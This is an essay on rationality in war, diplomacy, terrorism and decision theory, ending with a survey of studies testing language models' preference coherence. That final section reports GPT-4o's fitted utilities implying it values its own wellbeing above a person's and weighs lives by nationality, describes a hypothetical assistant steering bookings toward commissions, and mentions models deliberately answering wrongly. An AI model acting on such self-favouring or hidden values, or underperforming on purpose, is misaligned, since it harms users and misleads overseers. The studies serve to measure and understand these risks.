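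To be believed, a country has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, which can bring war closer. Leaders can also make a public threat that would embarrass them at home if they abandoned it. Fearon calls this embarrassment an audience cost. According to MacLean, Mearsheimer and Rosato list audience costs theory as not credible, so a leader who relied on it would fail their test of rationality. Leaders may even try to seem irrational to make a threat more convincing.

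War can also break out when two sides agree about everything except whether they can trust a promise. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. The winner of a war takes all that remains, and B loses 10 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will rise to 0.8 next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, A can offer it all of this year's prize, but A will leave it little more than 10 next year, because a war would then be worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. Waiting brings B about 110, so it attacks.

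A would prefer to avoid this war, which is worth only 50 to it. If A gave B 100 this year and 40 next year, B would end up with 140 and A with 60, and both would do better than if they fought. But once A is stronger, nobody can make it hand over the 40. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining country fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

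Mearsheimer calls the invasion of Ukraine a preventive war, and Fearon's argument shows how such a war could be rational even though both sides suffer terribly. This one was rational only if Putin had good evidence that Russia's bargaining position would get much worse and that no agreement about Ukraine's neutrality would last. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises may look alike even though only one ends in war, and explaining the difference is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

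### What case studies can show

A good case study can refute a particular charge, such as that a leader acted on a whim, by documenting that he heard several serious objections and answered them. It is much harder for case studies to show that most states are rational most of the time. Mearsheimer and Rosato gave themselves a hard test by choosing decisions that others call irrational, but such decisions aren't a representative sample, so their ten rational cases and four exceptions don't show how often states are rational.

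Mearsheimer and Rosato also cover their cases quickly. MacLean notes that they give one paragraph to the deliberation over America's advance into North Korea in 1950, and that it never mentions Douglas MacArthur, the general in command. Gluck says they show that France's policy after the Munich crisis fitted realism, but not that French leaders reasoned as realists. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that they studied a large secondary literature that reflects the original documents, and that Yarhi-Milo names no evidence they missed. But historians write about what interests them, and a historian who knows that a plan failed may give the warnings more space than they deserved at the time.

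Leaders also leave misleading records. Fearon describes how the German chancellor in 1914, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid the strength of his support for Austria so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. A speech meant to mislead a leader's enemies will also mislead historians who take it at face value. Putin's speech explained the war to Russians and foreign governments, and he would have had reason to present the war as self-defence whatever his motive.

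Historians learn more from what officials told one another in private before anyone knew the result. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty at the council that decided on war in February 1904. Historians can therefore say that Japan's leaders knew they were gambling, and could say so even if Japan had lost. Mearsheimer and Rosato cite nothing comparable from Moscow in 2022.

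## Game theory and conflict data on when irrationality pays

Japan won the war it started in 1904, but one victory doesn't show that the decision to fight was a good one. Even if we judge rationality by results over many decisions, we can end up calling an irrational agent rational, because in some situations an agent who seems irrational, or really is, does better than a sensible one.

### Newcomb's problem

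"Rational agents should WIN," Yudkowsky wrote in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). He did not mean that they should be selfish. He was discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Nozick was the first to examine in print. Nozick credited it to the physicist William Newcomb, according to the university lecture *Newcomb's problem*.

A woman enters a room with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time about either kind of chooser, forecast what she would do. He put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to leave the $1,000 behind. The expected sums are

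one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

These calculations treat her choice as evidence of what the predictor did. Causal decision theorists think she should consider only what her choice can cause, and it can't change what is already in the boxes. If *q* is the chance that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

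If 100 people take one box and 100 take both, the first group will leave with about $99 million in total and the second with about $1.1 million. The philosopher David Lewis, who would have taken both, replied in 1981 that the predictor had reserved the riches for people who would choose irrationally. A woman who takes both boxes and finds only $1,000 has received all the money available to her, because the opaque box was already empty when she walked in.

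Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons. If a strange being instead paid people only for choosing options in alphabetical order, it would be rewarding a particular way of thinking, and a good reasoner could miss out through no fault of her own.

That is a fair reply to the complaint of bias, but it doesn't show that she could have made herself richer once she was in the room. The slogan doesn't settle the problem, because each side can say that it wins on a different comparison. People who would take one box end up richer than people who wouldn't, but anyone who takes both gets more than she would have got by taking one from the same room.

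A method's success in this one puzzle also doesn't show that it succeeds in general. Yudkowsky wanted a precise theory that would recommend taking one box without giving absurd advice elsewhere. He and Nate Soares later proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if she were settling what her way of deciding will produce wherever it matters, including in the predictor's forecast. The essay *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory makes "insane recommendations" in other cases. In one of them, a person can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under the theory, she should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed.

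The theory's defenders have a stronger case if the demand is larger. Suppose blackmailers demand $1,000 from everyone they expect to pay, and mistakenly approach one in a hundred of those who won't. Exposure costs the victim $50,000. A policy of paying therefore costs $1,000, while a policy of refusing costs $500 on average. Once a demand has arrived, however, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $50,000. Someone who judges the whole policy by its results will call refusal rational, but someone who judges the act by what it can still achieve will call it ruinous.

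### The robber and the drug

Parfit described a more violent case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. Giving in may not save them, since the robber could kill the whole family to stop them identifying his car. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber's best course is to run before the police arrive.

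Taking the drug was rational because it gave the family their best chance of surviving. Parfit holds that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier argued instead that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, although he later made an exception for carrying out threats that have failed.

Parfit's verdict is more convincing for the drugged man. It is sensible to accept an anaesthetic before an operation, but that doesn't make what the patient mutters under it sensible. The blackmail victim is harder to judge because she can still reason. She might say, like Thornley's student who remembers what she has turned down, that she is carrying out a plan she had good reason to adopt. But the reason for adopting the plan was to deter blackmailers, and it has just failed to do that.

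The same distinction makes Newcomb's problem less puzzling. If someone offered the woman a pill the day before the prediction that would make her take one box, a causal decision theorist would tell her to take it, because it would affect the prediction. He would still say that leaving the $1,000 behind the next day was a mistake caused by the pill. So a person can agree that irrationality is often beneficial without redefining "rational" to include whatever is beneficial.

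### A game of chicken

Parfit's man remembers the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that a rational person's traits can be a handicap in a conflict. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it, unless he seems not to care or not to be thinking. Someone like that may also be hard to threaten. Campbell-Seremetis separates these two advantages in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen* (2020) and complains that Schelling never settled what he meant by irrationality. Schelling's examples include emotional decisions, indifference to losses and a puppy that can't understand speech.

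In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each must decide whether to swerve. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your opponent's.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| You drive straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the chance, in your opponent's opinion, that you will never swerve, and suppose she expects you to swerve otherwise. Her expected payoffs are

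swerving: 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*

driving straight: 0 × *p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*.

Swerving is better for her when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, that is, when *p* is above 1/3, so you don't have to convince her that you are mad. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that you are, she expects 2.6 from swerving and 2.4 from driving straight, so she swerves and you get 4.

*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (Seitz and Talmadge, 2025) describes a drunk driver in a small car facing a sober driver in a large one. The large car would do more damage in a crash, which would normally give its driver the advantage. But the drunk driver may be unable to weigh that danger, and the sober driver has to allow for that possibility.

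The method fails if both drivers use it. Suppose two sane drivers would both swerve, by custom, and that each can take a drug beforehand that makes swerving impossible. If only one takes it, and the other can see that he has, the sane driver swerves and the payoffs are 4 and 2. If both take it, they crash and get nothing. Choosing whether to go mad is therefore another game of chicken with the same payoffs. If each driver independently takes the drug with probability *m*, the average payoff to each is

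3(1 − *m*)² + (4 + 2)*m*(1 − *m*) = 3(1 − *m*²).

Each driver's average payoff is 3 if nobody takes the drug, 2.25 if each takes it half the time and 0 if both always do. A driver who only pretends to be mad can still swerve at the last moment, but an opponent who suspects this will put *p*, the chance that the driver goes straight, below 1/3 and drive straight.

### Leaders with a reputation for madness

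In a 1959 lecture on the political uses of madness, the strategist Daniel Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who everyone believes is at least 1% likely to do anything. If the victim would lose 1,000 units in a war and 5 by giving in, a 1% chance of war makes giving in the better choice, because the expected loss from resisting is 10. Richard Nixon later told an aide that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to stop the war, and called this his "Madman Theory". Ellsberg said he had meant his argument as a warning about America's enemies, and he did not believe Nixon got the idea from him.

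Ellsberg also described a blackmailer who is consistent and predictable but doesn't mind the costs of war, or will accept nothing short of total victory. This man is instrumentally rational, however alarming his goals. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus (2019) builds on this point by distinguishing leaders who seem to calculate but have extreme preferences from leaders who seem to act without weighing the consequences. She also distinguishes madness that opponents think is limited to certain issues or provocations from madness they think is part of the leader's character. She predicts a different effect for each combination and illustrates each with a case.

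| What opponents believe | Limited to some issues or provocations | Part of the leader's character |
|---|---|---|
| He calculates from extreme preferences | Helps him: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Harms him: Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush |
| He sometimes acts without weighing consequences | May help him: Khrushchev over Berlin | Harms him: Qaddafi against Reagan |

The last column is there because a threat has to come with a promise. A suspect told "Stop or I'll shoot" has a reason to stop only if he believes the officer won't shoot him once he stops. A leader who seems to want war over everything, or who might attack whenever he is in a bad mood, can't make that promise believable. His opponents may prefer to fight him now, before he gets stronger.

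British ministers in 1938 often called Hitler mad, but after meeting him Neville Chamberlain told his cabinet that Hitler showed "no signs of insanity". According to McManus, British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences about uniting Germans, and believed or hoped that these were limited to that issue. They gave him the Sudetenland. In March 1939 he seized Prague, where few Germans lived, and within weeks Britain had promised to defend Poland.

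McManus chose cases like this because they fitted her types, so they illustrate her theory better than they test it. For a broader test in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2020), McManus counted how often news reports described leaders as mad and compared these reputations with records of military threats and uses of force between states. One dataset had 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders and covered who started disputes with whom. The other covered 759 disputes and whether the target responded with military threats or force, which it did in 42% of them.

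Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely to become targets of disputes. The corrected estimates imply that if the chance of a given rival starting a dispute with a leader would otherwise be 1%, it is about 8% when the leader has a strong reputation for madness and 1.6% when the reputation is slight. When leaders with a strong reputation started disputes themselves, their targets were more likely to resist. If the chance of a military response would otherwise be 50%, a strong reputation raises it to about 67%.

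The finding about becoming a target held up in almost every version of the analysis that McManus tried. The finding about resistance is less certain. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation, and the effect vanished when she averaged reputations over five or ten years. She adjusted for how many disputes each leader had recently started, but rivals may still be responding to the alarming things a leader does rather than to his being called mad. Campbell-Seremetis also points out that news reports may not reflect what foreign governments believed.

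McManus did find one group that benefited. Leaders with only a slight reputation for madness met less resistance in the disputes they started if their country held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power. This fits her argument about promises, since a weak country can't easily make further demands later. But weakness did not protect such leaders from becoming targets, so the support for her explanation is mixed.

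Experimenters can separate the effect of a leader's reputation for madness from that of his past behaviour by describing imaginary leaders to survey respondents. *Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five such experiments, which support the madman theory more clearly than most earlier research did. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages against foreign opponents but made him less popular at home. Opponents who see this may doubt that he can keep up a costly policy. Survey respondents risk nothing by standing firm or giving way, so the size of the advantage in a real crisis is uncertain.

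Leaders who only pretend to be mad also have trouble making themselves understood. In 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of some nuclear forces, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressuring North Vietnam. Seitz and Talmadge report that Moscow noticed the alert but could not tell what it was for, and may have thought it concerned a border war with China.

Donald Trump has openly tried to gain leverage by seeming irrational. In 2017 he told his trade representative to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute", according to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*. The article argues that he weakened his position in 2025 when he paused his tariffs after American businesses and voters reacted badly, because the pause showed that he cared about the consequences. Seitz and Talmadge accept that he won concessions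 from Britain, but they attribute these to America's economic strength.

Trump's war with Iran is a starker example. On 7 April 2026 he wrote that "a whole civilisation will die tonight", and before his deadline passed he agreed to a ceasefire that Pakistan had brokered. Lowy Institute's *How Trump got Iran wrong* adds that he called Iran's ten-point plan a workable basis for talks, and that Iran then refused his demands about its nuclear programme. Supporters of the madman theory can therefore cite the ceasefire, while critics can cite its terms. Drezner, in *The Beclowning of the Madman Theory*, quotes the verdict that Trump has every quality of a madman "except indifference to pain". Cato Institute's *Trump’s Madman Diplomacy Isn’t Working on Iran* offers a different explanation, that it is harder to make a country stop doing something than to deter it from starting. Nobody can tell from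 one ceasefire how much the threat contributed, since both sides also had ordinary reasons to stop fighting.

### Whether terrorist groups are strategists

Many political scientists have treated terrorist groups as weak players who choose violence because it works, although people often call terrorists irrational for killing strangers and sometimes themselves. In 2003 Robert Pape examined 11 completed suicide attack campaigns and counted six in which the target government made significant concessions.

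The political scientist Max Abrahms disputed this in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He studied 28 groups that the American government listed as terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only three of their 42 policy goals, or 7%. Groups that attacked mainly civilians did worse than groups that attacked mainly military targets. Two years later, in *What Terrorists Really Want*, he listed other habits that a political strategist should avoid: rejecting generous compromises, changing demands, carrying out attacks without claiming them, fighting rivals who share the same aims, and carrying on after the grievance has gone. He concluded that many members join and stay much more for the companionship of a close group than for its political programme.

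A 7% success rate doesn't by itself show that fighting was a mistake. If a group values its goal at 100 and its losses from fighting at 5, a 7% chance of success gives it an average net gain of 2, and it may have no better option. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in 2008 that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns since 1900 had succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. This suggests that many armed groups had a better option. But a nonviolent campaign needs many people, and a group of fifty is too small to organise a general strike.

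Abrahms's critics, Chenoweth among them, also think his standard for calling a group strategic was too strict. Several of the habits he lists have strategic explanations. A group may reject a compromise because it doubts that the government will keep its word once the fighters disarm, which is Fearon's commitment problem. It may destroy a rival to make sure it rules the future state. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argued in 2006 that groups also use attacks to wreck peace talks or to prove they are more committed than their competitors. An attack may do either even if it fails to win concessions from the enemy government.

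This reply is risky because theorists can find some purpose for any attack after the event. To avoid that, they have to say in advance which attacks a group with a given purpose would not carry out. For example, if a group wants to wreck peace talks, its attacks should become more frequent when talks are going well.

Abrahms's own theory doesn't imply that terrorists are irrational either. A lonely young man who wants comrades and finds them in an underground cell has chosen an effective, if terrible, means to his goal. The group's attacks may still be a poor way to achieve its leaders' stated aims. Abrahms and Philip Potter reported in 2015 that groups with weak central leadership were more likely to attack civilians, which suggests that some of these attacks serve the people who carry them out rather than the leaders. So the dispute is mostly about what terrorists want and who in the group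 decides, and both sides can accept that terrorists respond to incentives.

### Mistakes about an adversary

Suppose a government fears an attack from a neighbour, which would mean a loss of 100. It can threaten to retaliate, which will stop the neighbour if and only if the neighbour weighs the consequences. Or it can strike first, with a loss of 40. If *u* is the chance that the threat would fail, relying on deterrence has an expected loss of 100*u*, so striking first is better only when *u* is above 0.4.

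| True chance that deterrence fails | What the government believes | What it does | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8, because it thinks the neighbour is mad | Strikes first | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.1, because it thinks the neighbour is sensible | Relies on its threat | 80 | 40 |

A government that wrongly calls its neighbour irrational therefore fights a war that it could probably have avoided. It may also make its belief come true, because a leader who could have been deterred has no reason to hold back once he expects an attack whatever he does. Campbell-Seremetis finds that leaders who seem irrational face more threats and force. He argues that American officials in the Korean War dealt differently with China and the Soviet Union because they thought the Chinese leaders irrational and the Soviet leaders reasonable.

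The opposite mistake takes several forms, and a stronger threat isn't always the remedy. A leader may be too sure of winning to take a threat seriously, like the commander who ignored his scouts. If a leader lashes out when people defy him in public, a louder threat may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent, and a private warning would be safer. Chamberlain made a different mistake. He was right that Hitler could calculate but wrong about how much Hitler wanted, so the concession he made to keep the peace left Hitler stronger.

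If a terrorist group is pursuing its political programme, a government may be able to end the violence with a deal that both sides can enforce. If its members mainly want to belong to the group, Abrahms thinks political concessions will achieve little. He recommends breaking up their social ties instead, for example by recruiting informers from within the group so that members stop trusting one another.

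A government that can't tell which kind of adversary it faces can look for measures that help against any of them. Trenches on the hill lower the commander's chance of winning and make defeat worse for him, so they give some protection even if he never considers the consequences of defeat. They also don't threaten him if he stays at home.

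## Laboratory tests of language models

Researchers can ask a language model, a program that learns to write by predicting text, to choose between thousands of pairs of outcomes and then ask again with the options swapped, which a government can't do with an adversary. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether models' choices are consistent with one another and whether more capable models are more consistent.

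### Choosing between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked each model to answer "A" or "B" to say which state it would prefer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that picked the parrot eight times in ten counted as preferring it over the alternative with probability 0.8.

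They then looked for utilities that would explain these choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), which allows for wavering, and the predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the prediction is 0.5. If they differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, it is about 0.84.

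Such utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose by tossing coins.

A model's forced choices may reflect only the test format, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities describe more than forced choices, although they don't explain many of the open answers.

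Some of the preferences were objectionable. To compare different goods, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of having *N* units of each good X:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*.

If two goods have the same *a*, and their values of *b* differ by 2.3*a*, ten units of one are worth one unit of the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. This method implies that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also implies that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o was not asked to approve these exchanges, and it may deny such preferences if asked directly. The rates come from curves fitted to many separate choices, so they can show a pattern that no single answer reveals, but they are only as reliable as the curves.

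### Improving one option

A set of utilities that fits a fixed list of choices may not predict choices outside the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by changing some of Mazeika's statements. They used a model to write seven versions of each statement, ordered from least to most desirable, for example from a crippling debt to a trivial one. They called each set of versions a ladder, and 100 ladders remained after people and a second model checked them.

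Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements from outside its ladder, 20 times against each. If a model prefers some outcome to a large debt, it should be at least as willing to accept the debt when the debt gets smaller. So the share of times it picks the ladder's version should never fall as the versions improve. With *p*₁ to *p*₇ for those shares, the requirement is

*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇.

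On average, 59.5% of these seven-point curves passed. Six models were tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
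| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and the smallest GPT-5.4 model did better with reasoning than the largest did without it. Larger models didn't always do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both columns.

The test is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole curve fail. If a model avoided a dip 92% of the time at each of the six steps, and the steps were independent, only about 61% of its curves would pass. The test can also be too easy, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time produces a flat line, which passes. Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect how little the changes affected its choices.

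Ajayi and colleagues provide good evidence that the models could tell the versions apart. When asked to compare two versions from the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. So a model might prefer the smaller debt to the larger one, yet accept the larger debt more often when each was paired with the same outside statement.

Scores were lowest on personal freedom and religion and highest on life and species. The paper suggests that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but the scores rest on few ladders: one for religion, three for personal freedom, and four for life and species.

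### Arithmetic and the utility axioms

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. In several model families, versions that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often. But some of the tests are easy for a model that can do arithmetic.

To test continuity, the researchers had the model choose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 with probability *p* and $10 otherwise. They raised *p* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and checked that the model switched to the gamble only once. They told it to maximise its monetary gain. The gamble pays 10 + 20*p* dollars on average, so it beats $20 when *p* is above 0.5, and a model that works this out will pass. The independence test used the same instruction. Good results on these two tests show that a model can pursue a goal it has been given,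 which is instrumental rationality, but they show little about whether it has settled preferences of its own.

To test completeness, Tak and colleagues asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and let the model answer "Indifferent". They counted it as a violation if the model's choice changed with the order or if it called the options incomparable. Few people would defend the mistake of letting the order decide the choice, but a model that can't rank two options may be like the student who couldn't rank medicine against music, and Thornley's argument gives no reason to call her irrational.

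One transcript shows how hard it is to tell whether an answer expresses a preference. A small model, asked to choose between $20 and $30, wrote that it had no preferences and couldn't receive money. It concluded in its reasoning that it should respond "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

Without instructions about money, reasoning models still tended to choose whatever paid most on average. But a model told to act as if mildly afraid never chose to gamble, however good the odds. Instructing the model to act out a mood and directly altering its internal activity both made its choices slightly less consistent with the axioms.

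### Why the findings differ

Mazeika's group looked for cycles among three outcomes, while Ajayi's looked for any dip in how often a model picked each of seven successively better versions. A dip can occur without a cycle. Suppose a model picks one version over an outside statement 90% of the time and the next, better version 85% of the time. The model fails Ajayi's test, but it still prefers both versions to the outside statement, so Mazeika's test would find no cycle.

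The two studies also differ in how similar their options are. Most of Mazeika's outcomes are unrelated, and a model may value them so differently that small variations in its judgments never change their order. The versions in a ladder are close together, so small changes in wording can more easily affect the model's choice. Someone may reliably prefer a house to a bicycle and still give inconsistent answers about houses with slightly different kitchens. Both groups could therefore be right about what they measured. Larger models may rank very different outcomes more firmly without ranking similar ones consistently.

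The two studies conflict less about model size than they seem to, because neither separates the effect of size from the effect of training. Mazeika's group compared 23 models of widely varying ability. Ajayi's group relied mainly on three sizes of GPT-5.4. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the small models may have learned their consistency from the larger ones.

The finding that reasoning helps is better supported, since two groups using different tests reached it. When a question has a calculable answer, reasoning helps for the obvious reason that the model can work the answer out. In the ladder test, reasoning may let a model notice the feature that makes one version better than another. However, reasoning doesn't help every model, since GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

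### Consistency without an answer key

Checking a model's consistency doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using such checks to train models as well as to test them. It relies on theorems with the same structure as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, in which an agent's answers satisfy certain conditions if and only if some set of probabilities or utilities could explain them. For a finite set of answers, a computer can check the conditions and calculate how badly the answers fail them. The continuity axiom isn't needed, because no finite set of choices can violate it.

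Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.4. An opponent can make a Dutch book against it by staking half a unit against each claim at the model's prices. If it rains, he loses 0.15 on the rain bet and gains 0.20 on the other. If it stays dry, he gains 0.35 on the rain bet and loses 0.30 on the other. Either way he makes 0.05 on a total stake of one unit, and no other pair of bets with the same total stake guarantees him more. Andrews would use this guaranteed profit as the penalty in training.

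He proposes a similar penalty for spending decisions. Imagine a model with £10 to spend on tea and coffee:

| Price of tea | Price of coffee | What the model buys | What the other basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | £8 |
| £2 | £1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | £8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had £2 left over. If it wants more of both goods, each choice implies that it prefers the basket it bought, so the two choices contradict each other. The contradiction would disappear if the model had slightly less than 80% of its budget to spend on the basket it rejected, because it could not then afford that basket. The score is therefore 0.8 and the penalty 0.2. Andrews reports that an earlier study found average scores above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments, but that the tests involved only two goods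 and relatively few budgets. A third penalty depends on whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could together explain a model's investments.

Training of this kind seems feasible. Andrews cites researchers who reduced a different inconsistency in models' forecasts by penalizing it during training. He also cites evidence that more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, so developers have a practical reason to care about consistency even if Kolodny is right that coherence has no value of its own.

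Like wide-scope rules, the penalties don't determine which answer should change. The model that gave 0.7 and 0.4 can avoid the penalty by moving to 0.6 and 0.4, but it can also do so by giving rain a probability of 1 every day of the year. Its answers would then be coherent but badly wrong. Andrews says that a coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, and that developers need other training signals too.

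### Poor reasoning and wrong values

A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight. The Monday flight is worth 10 to her, Tuesday's 6 and Wednesday's 4. The assistant's developers accidentally trained it to favour flights that earn a commission, so it ranks Tuesday's flight highest. It then misreads the timetable and books Wednesday's, which is worth 6 less to her than Monday's. The assistant's wrong values account for 4 of that loss and its poor reasoning for the other 2. If it had misread the timetable differently and booked Monday's flight, she would have lost nothing, because its poor reasoning would have offset its wrong values.

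Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, propose a way to measure the loss from poor reasoning. They take a utility function *U* as given and define "rational value risk" as

expected *U* of ideally reasoned answers − expected *U* of the model's actual answers.

For the assistant, *U* would be the commission, and the risk would be the difference between Tuesday's commission and Wednesday's. This calculation doesn't include the traveller's preference for Monday.

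This distinction is clear but hard to apply. For mathematics and programming, Qian and He give a correct answer a utility of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and assume that ideal reasoning would always be correct, so the risk equals the error rate. On recent competition mathematics, the risk was 0.431 for GPT-5.5 and 0.885 for the older Qwen2.5-72B, which had a risk of only 0.042 on school arithmetic problems. These figures show that the competition problems were harder, but not whether the errors came from reasoning or values, because a model that deliberately answered wrongly would get the same score as one that couldn't find the answer. Telling the two apart requires an assumption about what the model is trying to do, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

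Open conversation has no correct answers, so the researchers used replies from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of ideal ones. They also needed a judge to rate each reply.

| Model, on one set of conversations | Risk when the model judges its own replies | Risk when another model judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.122 | 0.402 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.133 | 0.361 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.007 | 0.166 |
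| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.002 | 0.079 |

No reply can be better than an ideal one, so the true risk can't be negative. The figure of −0.002 is within the margin of error of zero, which means Qwen2.5-72B rated its own replies about as highly as the supposedly ideal ones. Either it reasons almost perfectly by its own standards or, more probably, it is biased towards its own replies. The outside judge has values too, so the last column measures departures from those values as well as any failure of reasoning.

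Qian and He's voting results are more informative. They had a model answer each problem several times and took the most common answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's risk fell from 0.451 with two votes to 0.212 with 32. Voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, so much of the risk with two votes must have come from mistakes that varied between attempts, which a fixed wrong goal would not explain well.

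### Systematic errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this variation directly. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. One measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error (bias² plus variance). Incoherence can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

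Researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, although about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer. Among Qwen3 models, the random share of errors fell with size on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy.

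This is compatible with the finding that reasoning makes models more consistent, because Ajayi and Tak compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts by models that were already reasoning. A model that reasons for unusually long may be struggling with the problem. When Hägele's group gave models a larger allowance for reasoning, the random share fell slightly in all but one of them. Averaging several answers also reduced it, as voting did in Qian and He's study.

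"Incoherence" here also differs from the philosophers' sense of the word. A model may change its answer each time it is asked the same question without holding two conflicting beliefs at once, and it may contradict itself across different questions even if it answers each one the same way every time.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for 2025 models on tasks like the ones they tested. Bias, meaning systematic error, isn't evidence of a wrong goal, since a student who has memorised the wrong date for a battle will give it every time. The researchers believe the training objective in their tasks was close to what people wanted. They warn that where developers reward the wrong thing, systematic error could come to dominate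 as models get better at pursuing it.

### Whose goal defines success

Some tests build a goal into the definition of rationality. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields, from psychology to game theory. In its public goods game, each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pool, and a model scores as more rational the more it keeps. A model whose goal is for the whole group to do well therefore gets a low score for pursuing that goal sensibly. Another part of the benchmark counts cooperation in repeated games as collectively rational. The two scores measure different things, so averaging them into a single figure for rationality would make little sense.

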